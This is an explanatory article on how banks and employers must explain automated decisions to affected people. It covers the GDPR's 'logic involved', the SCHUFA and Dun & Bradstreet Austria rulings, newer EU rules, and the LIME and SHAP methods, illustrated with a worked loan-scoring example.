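# Explaining automated decisions to the people they affect: short written explanations, lay understanding and the GDPR's "logic involved"

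## What an affected person needs from an explanation

Banks, insurers, employers and telephone companies use computer models to decide whom to accept and on what terms. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people who face such automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation that must provide this information, called the controller in the GDPR, often tries to do so in a few sentences of plain text. Most affected persons are lay readers, with no training in statistics or machine learning and no inside knowledge of lending or hiring. It is an open question whether one text can be short, readable for them, true to the model and legally sufficient. Lawyers, computer scientists and psychologists have each worked on parts of this question.

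A woman applies online for a €10,000 loan, and the bank refuses her a minute later. The bank could tell her several true things. It could list the data it used, name her two missed card payments as the item that counted most against her, or tell her that she would have got the loan with €3,000 more in yearly income. It could also describe a similar earlier customer who failed to repay, explain how it treats applications in general, or send her the formula. Which of these would help depends on what she wants to do next and on what kind of model the bank uses.

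### How a model reaches a decision

A lender wants to know something it cannot observe, namely whether the applicant will repay. What it has instead are features: single items of information such as income, age or the number of missed payments. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write the decision as a rule with two parts. A model turns the recorded features x̃ into an estimated probability of repayment p̂(x̃), and the lender compares that estimate with a threshold τ:

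approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise refuse.

Suppose the bank's threshold is 0.90 and the model scores the applicant at 0.86. The bank refuses her the loan. With a threshold of 0.85, it would have approved her on the same data, so its refusal is partly due to how much risk it accepts, rather than to anything about her.

The notation also shows where a decision can go wrong. The recorded features may differ from the true ones because the applicant's employment status is out of date or the bank has used the court record of somebody with the same name. The estimated probability may differ from the true one because the model learned it from a limited set of past cases. Even with correct data and a perfect estimate, the bank cannot know whether she would repay. It refuses all applicants whose true probability of repaying is 0.86, although about 86 in every hundred would have repaid.

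Some models are simple enough to show people in full. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, calculates its new score by adding up points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. According to SCHUFA, people can do the sum themselves without statistical expertise because it reduced the number of scores and criteria. Decision trees are readable too. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) gives the example of a loan decision tree, in which a person can trace each step from income, employment and credit history to the decision.

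Other lenders have taken the opposite approach. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that the financial company Revolut built on its customers' banking events, for credit scoring among other tasks. The models have between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) presents a model of the same general type for predicting credit default at the Brazilian bank Nubank, and reports its deployment to more than 100 million users. Such models appeal to lenders because they are more accurate. On a standard measure of how well a lender ranks borrowers by risk, Nubank's model brought a 1.25% improvement, about three times what a commercially worthwhile new model usually brings.

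Such a model is too large and complex to read out to a customer. It contains millions of numbers, and no single one represents income or missed payments. The data pass through many layers of calculation, and the effect of a missed payment can depend on everything else in the file. The explanation therefore has to be separate from the model and much smaller, and somebody has to choose what goes into it.

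### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, such as "we refused your application mainly because of two missed payments". A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall, such as "income carries the most weight, and missed payments come next". In *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (explainable AI), Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) recommend local explanations for the people a decision affects and global ones for developers and auditors. That seems right for the refused applicant, though a local explanation doesn't show her whether the bank applies the same standard to other people.

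Methods for producing explanations differ in how much access to the model they need. A model-specific method uses the internal structure of one type of model, as when a bank reads off the branch of a decision tree that led to a refusal. A model-agnostic method only feeds inputs to the model and reads its outputs. The bank could, for instance, rerun the applicant's file with a slightly higher income each time until the refusal turned into an approval. This works whether the model is a twelve-line points table or has a billion parameters. The drawback, described in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), is that the method works from a sample of inputs and outputs, so its results can vary with the sample.

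Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually does. If the bank tells the applicant she was refused because of her income, but the model would have refused her at any income, the explanation is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds, and she has no way to notice. Douglas stresses that explanations of complex models from the outside are approximations, and become less reliable as the model becomes more complex.

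### Recourse and contestation

The applicant may accept the refusal and ask how she could get a loan next year. She is then seeking recourse, which means changing her circumstances to get a better decision, for example by paying off a credit card before applying again. Or she may think the bank is wrong and want the refusal withdrawn. Arguing that the decision was wrong is called contestation, and she might do it by showing that a debt in her file belongs to someone else.

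For Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse and contestation differ in what the applicant believes about the model. In recourse, she trusts its prediction that she would have failed to repay, and by clearing her debts she changes both whether she would repay and the decision. In contestation, she maintains that she would have repaid anyway, so only the decision needs to change. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse presupposes cooperation between the parties, whereas contestation is adversarial. An organisation that fears a loss of trust or a liability claim may prefer that nobody finds the error.

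The two aims also call for different facts. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant, Kenji. One more year of experience is the smallest change that would have got him hired, but he would also have been hired if he were white. Statements like these, about what would have had to be different for the decision to change, are called counterfactual explanations. Kenji can gain another year of experience, but having lacked it gives him little ground for complaint. To contest the decision, he needs the fact about his race, which he cannot change. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual will serve both purposes, because the features that people can change barely overlap with those that an employer must not use. An employer who gives Kenji only the explanation about experience has told him the truth but withheld the fact he needs to contest the decision.

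Even an explanation that gives someone the right fact may not be enough to overturn a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whose rejections for low-skill service jobs led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. It would have helped Behm to learn that a better test result would have got him an interview. But he would still have had to show that his bipolar disorder explained the result and had no bearing on the work. For that he needed reports from his earlier jobs, which no explanation of the model contains. Huang and Grote therefore set a fairly low standard. They hold that information supports contestation if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, though getting the decision overturned may take more.

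Some complaints are about neither the next application nor a mistake in the last one. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from the federation of German consumer organisations, covers complaints about the new score from March to May 2026. One consumer asked what a flat had to do with finances. Another, with more than €300,000 in ready money and no debts, felt wronged by a score of 695. Several objected to losing points for switching to a cheaper provider. A points table does not answer these people, because what they want is a reason why the criterion belongs in a credit score at all. Huang and Grote call this justification. It concerns the use of the model on everybody, and they think that experts have to supply it, with the public entitled to an assurance that they have done so. (Other consumers had a more basic grievance: they had asked which factors moved their score and received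 only a general reply.)

Interview evidence supports this. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 people with little or no experience of AI, including job-seekers, job counsellors, retirees and carers, ask whatever they liked about one of two systems. One was an algorithm that predicts employment chances, and the other was a health wristband for the elderly. Participants asked 69 questions about the system's background, such as why anyone wanted to introduce it, and 89 about its use in practice, including what options there were for correction. None of the question types in these two groups had a counterpart in an earlier catalogue drawn from AI developers and designers. However, the participants were voting on whether to adopt the system, which invites general questions. Someone who had just been refused something might well ask first about the reasons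 for their own refusal.

### Four constraints

Researchers and companies who explain decisions in a few sentences usually need a method that works on any model and produces short, readable text that conveys the "logic involved". Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) used similar criteria to choose the explanations for their experiments in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*.

The demand for a method that works on any model is practical, since organisations run different models and replace them but must still explain their decisions. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) makes the classic argument that developers remain free to use whatever model suits the task if the explanation treats the model as a black box. Douglas instead would restrict fully automated decisions to models that people can read, because he considers explanations from the outside unreliable.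 SCHUFA's points table is evidence that this is feasible for a credit score, though the complaints to the consumer organisations suggest that a readable model does not resolve every problem.

Most refusals arrive by letter, email or on-screen message, so a written explanation suits them. Researchers also have a reason to use only text, because if one explanation is a chart and another a paragraph, they cannot separate the effect of the content from the effect of the format. A recital of the GDPR, however, expressly allows visualisation where appropriate.

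The explanation must be short and readable, partly because the GDPR requires a concise and intelligible form and partly because its readers may have little background knowledge. Dhar and colleagues group the people involved with a model by what they know. Customers are the only group with little knowledge of either the technology, which developers know, or lending, which bankers know. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) observes that consumers sometimes receive formulas and weights without being told how these apply to their own situation.

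Without the last requirement, the "logic involved", a controller could satisfy the other three with a sentence such as "our system has carefully assessed your application". The information must let the affected person understand the decision and, if need be, contest it.

These demands can conflict. Suppose a bank's model uses forty features and its letter to an applicant names the three that counted most. The letter is readable, but if the applicant's file has a wrong entry for one of the other thirty-seven, the letter won't show it. A letter covering all forty would show the error, but the applicant may not read far enough to find it.

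In the Vienna dispute behind the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment (2025) of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weighting. An Austrian court found this insufficient, and a second thought it was not even accurate, since the information suggested that she was creditworthy. The second court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, her value on every factor, the intervals within which different data receive the same value, and a list of scores covering a whole year. But according to the CJEU, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, so an acceptable explanation lies somewhere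 between the agency's statement and the expert's list.

### What the evidence can establish

Legal texts and judgments establish what explanation a controller owes, but not whether anyone understands it, because a judge who calls an explanation intelligible has not tested it on readers. Mathematical analysis can prove that a certain type of explanation leaves something out, whatever the wording and for every model that meets the proof's assumptions. Experiments are needed to find out whether the omission matters to a person who has been refused a loan, and their results depend heavily on what the researchers measure. Researchers may ask readers whether they understand or test them with questions about the model, and the two methods can give different results. In the study by Schmude and colleagues, for example, participants grew more confident after the explanations but had difficulty judging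 their own understanding.

Surveys of legal experts provide an informed guess at what a court or data-protection authority would accept, which is useful while few courts or authorities have ruled. Letters and complaints from real cases show what organisations send and what people make of it. They are weak evidence of how common problems are, and vzbv warns that its own cases don't support any conclusion about this.

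Papers that describe an AI method as understandable usually haven't tested that claim with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study of some kind. The keyword search will have missed a few studies, but not enough to make them common.

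## What EU law requires of the explanation

The phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" occurs in three articles of the GDPR, none of which defines it. Article 13(2)(f) covers data that the controller collects from the person herself, such as the income a loan applicant types into the bank's form, and Article 14(2)(g) covers data from elsewhere, such as a credit agency's record of her missed payments. Under both, the controller must give this information without being asked, usually before it has decided anything. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to the information on request, including after a refusal. All three articles also require the controller to tell her how significant the processing is and what consequences it is likely to have for her.

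The duty clearly applies only to decisions covered by Article 22, which are those "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or a similarly serious impact. Recital 71 gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. Article 22 permits such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the bank relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the applicant the right to have a person intervene, to give her point of view and to contest the decision.

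Article 12(1) of the GDPR governs the form of this information. It must be concise, transparent and intelligible, and the controller must write it in plain language and make it easy to find. Recital 58 adds visualisation "where appropriate", so a bank need not limit its explanations to text.

Recital 71 is the only passage in the GDPR that mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals come before the articles of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties. Article 22(3), which is binding, lists the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision, but does not mention an explanation. Lawyers argued for years about what this omission meant.

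### The dispute over a right to explanation

Goodman and Flaxman started the debate in 2016 by writing that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation". They said an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. Their interest was mainly technical, and they wrote little about which article contained the right.

In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of particular automated decisions. In their view, it promised only a general explanation of how a system works. The European Parliament had wanted to put a right to an explanation of particular decisions in the binding article, but the legislators left it in the recital, which the three scholars thought looked deliberate. Articles 13 and 14 require information before any decision is made, so that information can only describe the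 system. Article 15 uses the same words, and they inferred that it means the same thing. They concluded that the GDPR gives people only a limited "right to be informed".

Selbst and Powles replied later that year that information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it, in particular to exercise her rights under the GDPR. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation can be so clearly separated. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a person with a full account of the system and of her own data can work out the decision. Malgieri and Comandé, also in 2017, defended a right to "legibility", meaning that people should be able to understand for themselves both the data and how an algorithm uses it.

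The sceptics' best argument was the omission from Article 22(3), and nobody refuted it. Their argument from identical wording was weaker, because the same phrase can require different information at different times, just as "the state of your account" means something different in January and in June. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) could settle the matter, and it first had to resolve an awkward question about credit agencies.

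### When a score counts as a decision

Banks often buy credit scores from an agency. The agency estimates the probability of repayment, and the bank only applies its threshold. SCHUFA, one such agency, argued that the banks alone therefore made the decisions.

The case, C-634/21, began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA for information about her data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. In its judgment of 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that calculating such a score automatically is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The referring German court reported that a poor score led to refusal in almost all applications for consumer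 loans.

The CJEU ruled this way mainly to avoid a gap in protection. Otherwise, the bank would have had to give the woman an explanation but couldn't have done so, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score. SCHUFA did know, but would not have had to give her one.

It is unclear how much a decision must depend on the score to count as drawing on it "strongly". A bank that refuses everyone below a certain score clearly qualifies. A landlord who considers the score along with payslips and a reference from the last landlord may not, and then the agency need not explain the score. Even when an agency does explain its score, it may not know the bank's threshold, so it cannot always tell the applicant what would have turned the refusal into an approval.

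### CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Vienna customer with the €10 phone contract, whom the judgment calls CK, had been trying to get an explanation since before the SCHUFA case reached the EU Court of Justice. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet, the agency that had scored her, to explain the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the "equal weighting" answer was not enough and that the company had not given sufficient reasons for withholding more.

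That ruling was final, but the company gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, nevertheless decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again. The Administrative Court in Vienna then had to decide exactly what the company must hand over, and appointed its expert to work this out.

Most of the expert's list would have shown CK how the company arrived at her score. The last item, the year of comparison scores calculated under the same rule, would have let her check whether the company's account was true. The Vienna court considered this check essential, because a right to information is of little use if the controller can give false information without anyone noticing. The court had reason to worry about this, since the company had sent CK a good score and the phone operator a bad one.

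The CJEU gave its answer in February 2025. It first compared the official language versions, which are equally authoritative. Where the English has "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese versions have words for "useful", the Romanian has "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish stress importance. The German word, like the English one, can mean both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The CJEU treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be useful, relevant, important and intelligible. It did the same with "logic", for which the Czech version has a word for "procedure" and the Polish a word for "principles". The central holding is therefore that the person is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach a specific result.

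The CJEU then considered the purpose of the right of access, which in general lets people check that their data are correct and that the processing is lawful. For automated decisions, it held that the main purpose is to let people use their rights in Article 22(3), above all the right to contest the decision. They cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The CJEU derived "a genuine right to an explanation" from this purpose and recital 71. The right covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person concerned. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had thought that the GDPR gave people only an account of the mechanism. Because the CJEU found the right in Article 15, it did not need to read the missing word "explanation" into Article 22(3).

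The Vienna court asked whether information is meaningful only if it lets the person challenge the decision in a "real, profound and promising way". The CJEU required that the person be able to exercise their rights "effectively" and dropped the word "promising". A controller must therefore give an explanation that the person can use to challenge the decision, even if the challenge is unlikely to succeed.

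The CJEU ruled that neither a bare formula nor a description of every step is an adequate explanation. It cited official guidelines on automated decisions, which tell controllers to find simple ways to convey the rationale behind a decision or the criteria used to reach it, but do not require them to disclose the full algorithm. Controllers must still explain even the most complicated operations.

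The CJEU had already acknowledged in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening air passengers, that AI can make the reasons for a result impossible to trace and so, as Górski recalls, deprive people of their right to an effective remedy. Unlike Douglas, the CK judgment does not demand readable models. A bank may use a model with a billion parameters, but it bears the risk of being unable to explain that model.

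For scoring like CK's, the CJEU suggested that the national court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. Developers of explanation methods have good reason to like it, because a bank can produce a counterfactual for any model and state it in one sentence.

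### "The procedure and principles actually applied"

A single sentence may not be enough. Suppose the bank writes only, "With €3,000 more in yearly income, you would have received the loan." This local explanation may be true, but it does not tell the applicant that the bank used her payment record, or that it estimates a probability and compares it with a threshold.

The judgment allows two readings. The generous reading is that the national court may accept the statement about changed data as the whole explanation. The stricter reading is that the CJEU was only describing something clear enough to satisfy Article 12(1), which concerns form, and that the content must still meet the rest of the judgment. The stricter reading fits better, because the sentence just before the suggestion requires the description to show the person which of her data the controller used. The CJEU's press release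 *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but it presents the statement about changed data as a way to meet "the requirements of transparency and intelligibility", which again suggests that the CJEU was addressing form.

If the stricter reading is right, a bank needs to combine some general information about its procedure with the reasons for the individual result. It could still be brief:

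> We estimated how likely you are to repay using the income, job and debts you entered and the payment record from the credit agency. We lend only if the estimate is above 90%. Yours was 86%, mainly because of two missed card payments. It would have been above 90% if your yearly income had been €3,000 higher.

This text mentions the data, the procedure, the result and the effect of a change in about sixty words. It comes much closer to what the judgment requires than the single sentence, though a court might still ask for more about how the system weighs one item against another.

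The requirement to explain the "principles" is harder to meet. Anyone can state the principles of a points table, which gives a fixed number of points for each factor. In a large model, the effect of a missed payment depends on the rest of the file, so the bank can either state a general rule that is only roughly true or describe this one file without giving a rule. The judgment permits simplification, since it does not require the full algorithm, but it does not specify how much.

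However, the words "actually applied" limit what a controller can offer as an explanation. CK had received a good score, but the refusal was based on a bad one. The CJEU said she was entitled to see the profile that the phone operator had really relied on, because data that a controller generates about a person are also her personal data. If the two results differed, the company also had to explain the procedure behind the one it had used. An explanation of some other calculation, however clear, would not comply. Computer scientists call this requirement faithfulness. It creates a problem for methods that explain a complex model with a simpler imitation, because the controller did not apply the imitation. The CJEU did not have to decide whether a close imitation is good enough.

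Under the judgment, the applicant's right to check whether her entries are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which give her access to the data, and not from the clause about logic. So a bank whose model uses forty features might send a short explanation along with a complete list of her data. The explanation could stay readable, and the list would let her spot an error such as a debt that belongs to somebody else. But she would have to connect the two herself, and she might dismiss as harmless an error that led the bank to refuse the loan.

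### Trade secrets and the checking of explanations

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, if it has commercial value for that reason, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A scoring formula can easily meet this definition. Austrian law went further and, as a rule, denied people access to their data if that would endanger a business or trade secret.

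The CJEU held that this rule was incompatible with the GDPR, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. A recital of the GDPR protects trade secrets, but not to the point of refusing the person all information. A controller that wants to withhold something must therefore give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of comparison scores might have done.

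This takes the decision about secrecy away from the company. It doesn't give CK the means of checking that the Vienna court wanted her to have, because the CJEU did not hold that she must receive the comparison scores. An authority can check for her, because the GDPR lets it obtain from a controller all the information it needs for its work. A reader of the sixty-word letter therefore has to trust that it is true unless she complains or sues, which can take years. In CK's case, more than five years passed between the final Austrian ruling and the CJEU's answer, which the Vienna court then still had to apply.

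### Newer rights for borrowers and for people judged by AI

The GDPR right may not apply if an employee makes the final decision, and a borrower may be able to seek an explanation only from the credit agency, which can explain the score but not the refusal. Two later EU laws narrow these gaps. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 requires member states to give borrowers a right to an explanation, in national laws that apply from 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act of 2024 contains another such right, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists most of these systems by area of use, including recruitment and the assessment of people's creditworthiness.

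| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8)(a) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The lender | The organisation that uses the AI system |
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Decisions based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
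| What to explain | The logic involved, the significance and the likely consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

For a consumer loan, the directive is the most useful of the three. It applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The lender must give an explanation even if the score came from an agency, and must cover how the processing affected the decision, including the role of the lender's own rules. The applicant can also express her view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. But the directive covers only consumer credit. It excludes mortgages, and a monthly phone contract like CK's is not normally a credit agreement.

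The directive requires a "clear and comprehensible explanation", and Górski wants courts to read "explanation" broadly. He argues that the lender should give both a technical account of how the model reached its result and a legal justification showing that it was entitled to decide on these grounds. Article 18 offers some support for this, because it also limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances, and only so far as is necessary and proportionate to the loan. A borrower who sees that the bank used her taste in music, for example, could object that the law does not allow it. But the right is to an explanation of the assessment and its logic. It seems a stretch to read this as requiring every lender to justify each criterion in every letter, although a court could well require a lender to justify a criterion that a borrower has contested.

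Article 86 of the AI Act can give people a right to an explanation even when a person makes the final decision. For example, an employer's system might rank 200 applicants, after which a manager reads the first twenty files and chooses one. The employer may argue that the GDPR right does not apply because a person made the choice. Under Article 86, the applicant in 34th place could learn that the system had ranked everyone, that the manager never opened her file, and what the main reasons for her rejection were. She might still not learn how the ranking works, because the article mentions the system's role but not its logic.

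It is disputed whether Article 86 covers credit scoring. Paragraph 3 limits the right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not already provide it, and Górski concludes that the article doesn't apply to credit scoring, for which he treats the Consumer Credit Directive as the central provision. His conclusion is convincing for an ordinary consumer loan but less so for credit in general, because Article 86 gives way only "to the extent that" another law provides the right. A mortgage applicant has no such right under the directive and may have none under the GDPR either if an employee made the decision, in which case no other law would displace Article 86. The drafters also excluded one area of Annex III by name, critical infrastructure, and could have done the same for credit.

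### What has been postponed and what may change

Article 86 may have little practical effect for now. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III. The regulation did not change Article 86, which is in a later chapter, so on paper that article has applied since 2 August 2026.

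But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and without them it is unclear what Article 86 can refer to. Under the transitional rule in Article 111(2), the AI Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date on. This rule covers every scoring or recruitment system in use today. Read literally, it means a bank could keep using such a system after December 2027 without significantly changing its design, and not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) The delay does not affect the GDPR right, since the amended AI Act leaves the GDPR unchanged apart from special rules on testing for bias and on using personal data in supervised trials.

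The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, objects that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let a bank call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made the same decision. EDRi expects automated decisions to become the default in credit and employment as a result. If EDRi is right, fewer people would deal with an employee who could tell them what went wrong, so more would depend on the explanation.

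The governments of the member states seemed less keen on the changes to Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed their apparent removal from a compromise text that emerged in the spring. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Parliament paused its talks on the package at one point after a split in its largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, the running coverage by the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR amendments as planned. Articles 15 and 22 therefore remain in force as the CJEU interpreted them.

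## How the methods work and what they can say in a few sentences

The CJEU has ruled on what an affected person must learn, but a controller with a complex model still has to extract that information from the model. Computer scientists have developed several model-agnostic methods for doing this. The methods can produce quite different texts about the same refusal, and applying them all to a formula small enough to check by hand is the easiest way to show why.

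Suppose a bank scores loan applicants as follows, with income and loan in thousands of euros:

score = 40 + income − 1.5 × loan − 8 × missed payments + years at address

The bank approves everyone with at least 50 points. One applicant earns €28,000 a year and asks for €12,000. She has missed one payment and has lived at her address for two years. Her score is 40 + 28 − 18 − 8 + 2 = 44, so the bank refuses her. Someone with average entries would score 63.

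| | Applicant | Average | Her points compared with the average | Single change that gets her the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €28,000 | €34,000 | −6 | €34,000 |
| Loan | €12,000 | €10,000 | −3 | €8,000 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.25 | −6 | 0 |
| Years at address | 2 | 6 | −4 | 8 |

Each change in the last column would be enough if her other entries stayed the same. Of these, she can change only the loan amount today. She can't raise her income overnight, undo a missed payment or make the years pass faster.

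The bank could print this formula in the letter, but the methods below work without it, as they would have to if the model were much larger.

### LIME

Even a very complicated model may behave almost like a simple weighted sum if one looks only at applications that differ a little from each other. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a method on this idea and called it LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". To explain the applicant's score, the bank would take four steps:

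1. Make several thousand copies of her application and change the entries in each copy at random.
2. Run the copies through the model and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight, close to 1 if it resembles her real application and close to 0 if it does not.
4. Find the weighted sum of at most K features that best reproduces the scores, with errors on the heavily weighted copies counting most.

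In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with no more than K features in g

Here f(z) is the real model's score for a copy z, and g(z) is the simple model's score. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the real application x. The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

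The bank's formula is itself a weighted sum, so LIME recovers it completely if K is 4. If K is 2, two features have to go, and which two depends on how much each entry varies among the copies. Suppose incomes typically vary by €8,000, loans by €4,000, missed payments by one and time at the address by four years. These variations move the score by 8, 6, 8 and 4 points, so income and missed payments stay in. The text could be:

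> For applications similar to yours, each additional €1,000 of yearly income raises the score by 1 point. Each missed payment lowers it by 8 points.

If the loans varied by €6,000 instead, the loan amount would move the score by 9 points, and the letter would mention it, even though the model and the applicant were the same.

The bank therefore has to choose a distance, a width, a way of varying the entries and a number of features. Ribeiro and colleagues thought lay readers might be comfortable with a small number of weighted features. They kept the number, K, constant in their experiments but suggested it could be as large as the reader can handle. They conceded that if a model doesn't behave much like a weighted sum even for inputs close to the application, there may be no faithful explanation of this type. The bank can measure how well g fits the copies and print that figure, but a lay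 reader would hardly know what to do with it.

Because the copies are random, an applicant who asks twice might also get two different lists of reasons for the same decision. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) calls for more attention to this type of uncertainty.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The LIME text gives the effect of another €1,000 or another missed payment. It doesn't give how much each of the applicant's own entries worsened her result, which can only be measured by comparison with something, such as the average applicant.

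The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) made it the basis of SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treating the features as the players and the score as the result. The calculation starts with the average score of 63 and replaces the average entries with the applicant's own, one at a time. Her income brings the score down to 57, her loan to 54, her missed payment to 48 and her time at the address to 44. Each feature's share is the change in the score when its entry is replaced, so the shares are −6, −3, −6 and −4.

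The order makes no difference here, but it does in most complex models. The Shapley value of a feature i is therefore its average effect over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i, and n is the number of features. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the effect of adding i after them. Here v(S) is the expected score of someone who shares the applicant's values for the features in S, with everything else unknown. For a weighted sum of independent features, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. For the loan, that is −1.5 × (12 − 10) = −3.

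Lundberg and Lee showed that only this way of dividing up a score meets all three of these conditions: the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This makes the method attractive for a letter, since a bank can say that its figures account for every point of difference from the average.

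However, forty features give more than a trillion sets, so software estimates the shares from a sample. It also commonly assumes that the features are independent and fills in the unknown entries from other people's files. The model may then have to score a combination, such as an income of €15,000 and a loan of €80,000, that the bank has never seen and the model wasn't trained on.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten methods from 1 to 5. They gave SHAP a 5 and LIME a 2 for naming only features that matter, and SHAP a 4 and LIME a 1 for stability. They based these ratings on other studies rather than their own tests, so the numbers only rank the methods against each other. SHAP's top marks apply only to exact SHAP values, which a bank whose model uses forty features will rarely have.

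A full SHAP text for the applicant is still fairly short:

> Your score was 19 points below the average. Your income and your missed payment account for 6 points each, your time at your address for 4, and the amount you requested for 3.

With forty features, the bank would have to cut the list. If it gives the top two reasons, the applicant reads this:

> We refused your application mainly because of your income and your missed payment.

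This explanation is accurate but leaves out the loan amount, so the applicant doesn't learn that she could have the loan today if she asked for €4,000 less.

### Choosing the comparison

American lenders have sent out lists like this for decades, because US credit law requires them to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) reports that lenders in practice give no more than four. The official commentary, first published in 1985, suggests two ways of finding them. A lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

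For the bank's formula, comparing the applicant with all applicants uses the same arithmetic as SHAP, so the top two reasons are again income and the missed payment. Comparing her with people who only just passed can give different reasons. Suppose those people average an income of €29,000, a loan of €9,000, 0.75 missed payments and two years at their address, which gives 51.5 points. The applicant is then 1 point behind on income, 4.5 on the loan and 2 on missed payments, and level on time at her address. The top two reasons are then the loan amount and the missed payment. The official commentary allows either list, but only the second includes something she can change, the loan amount.

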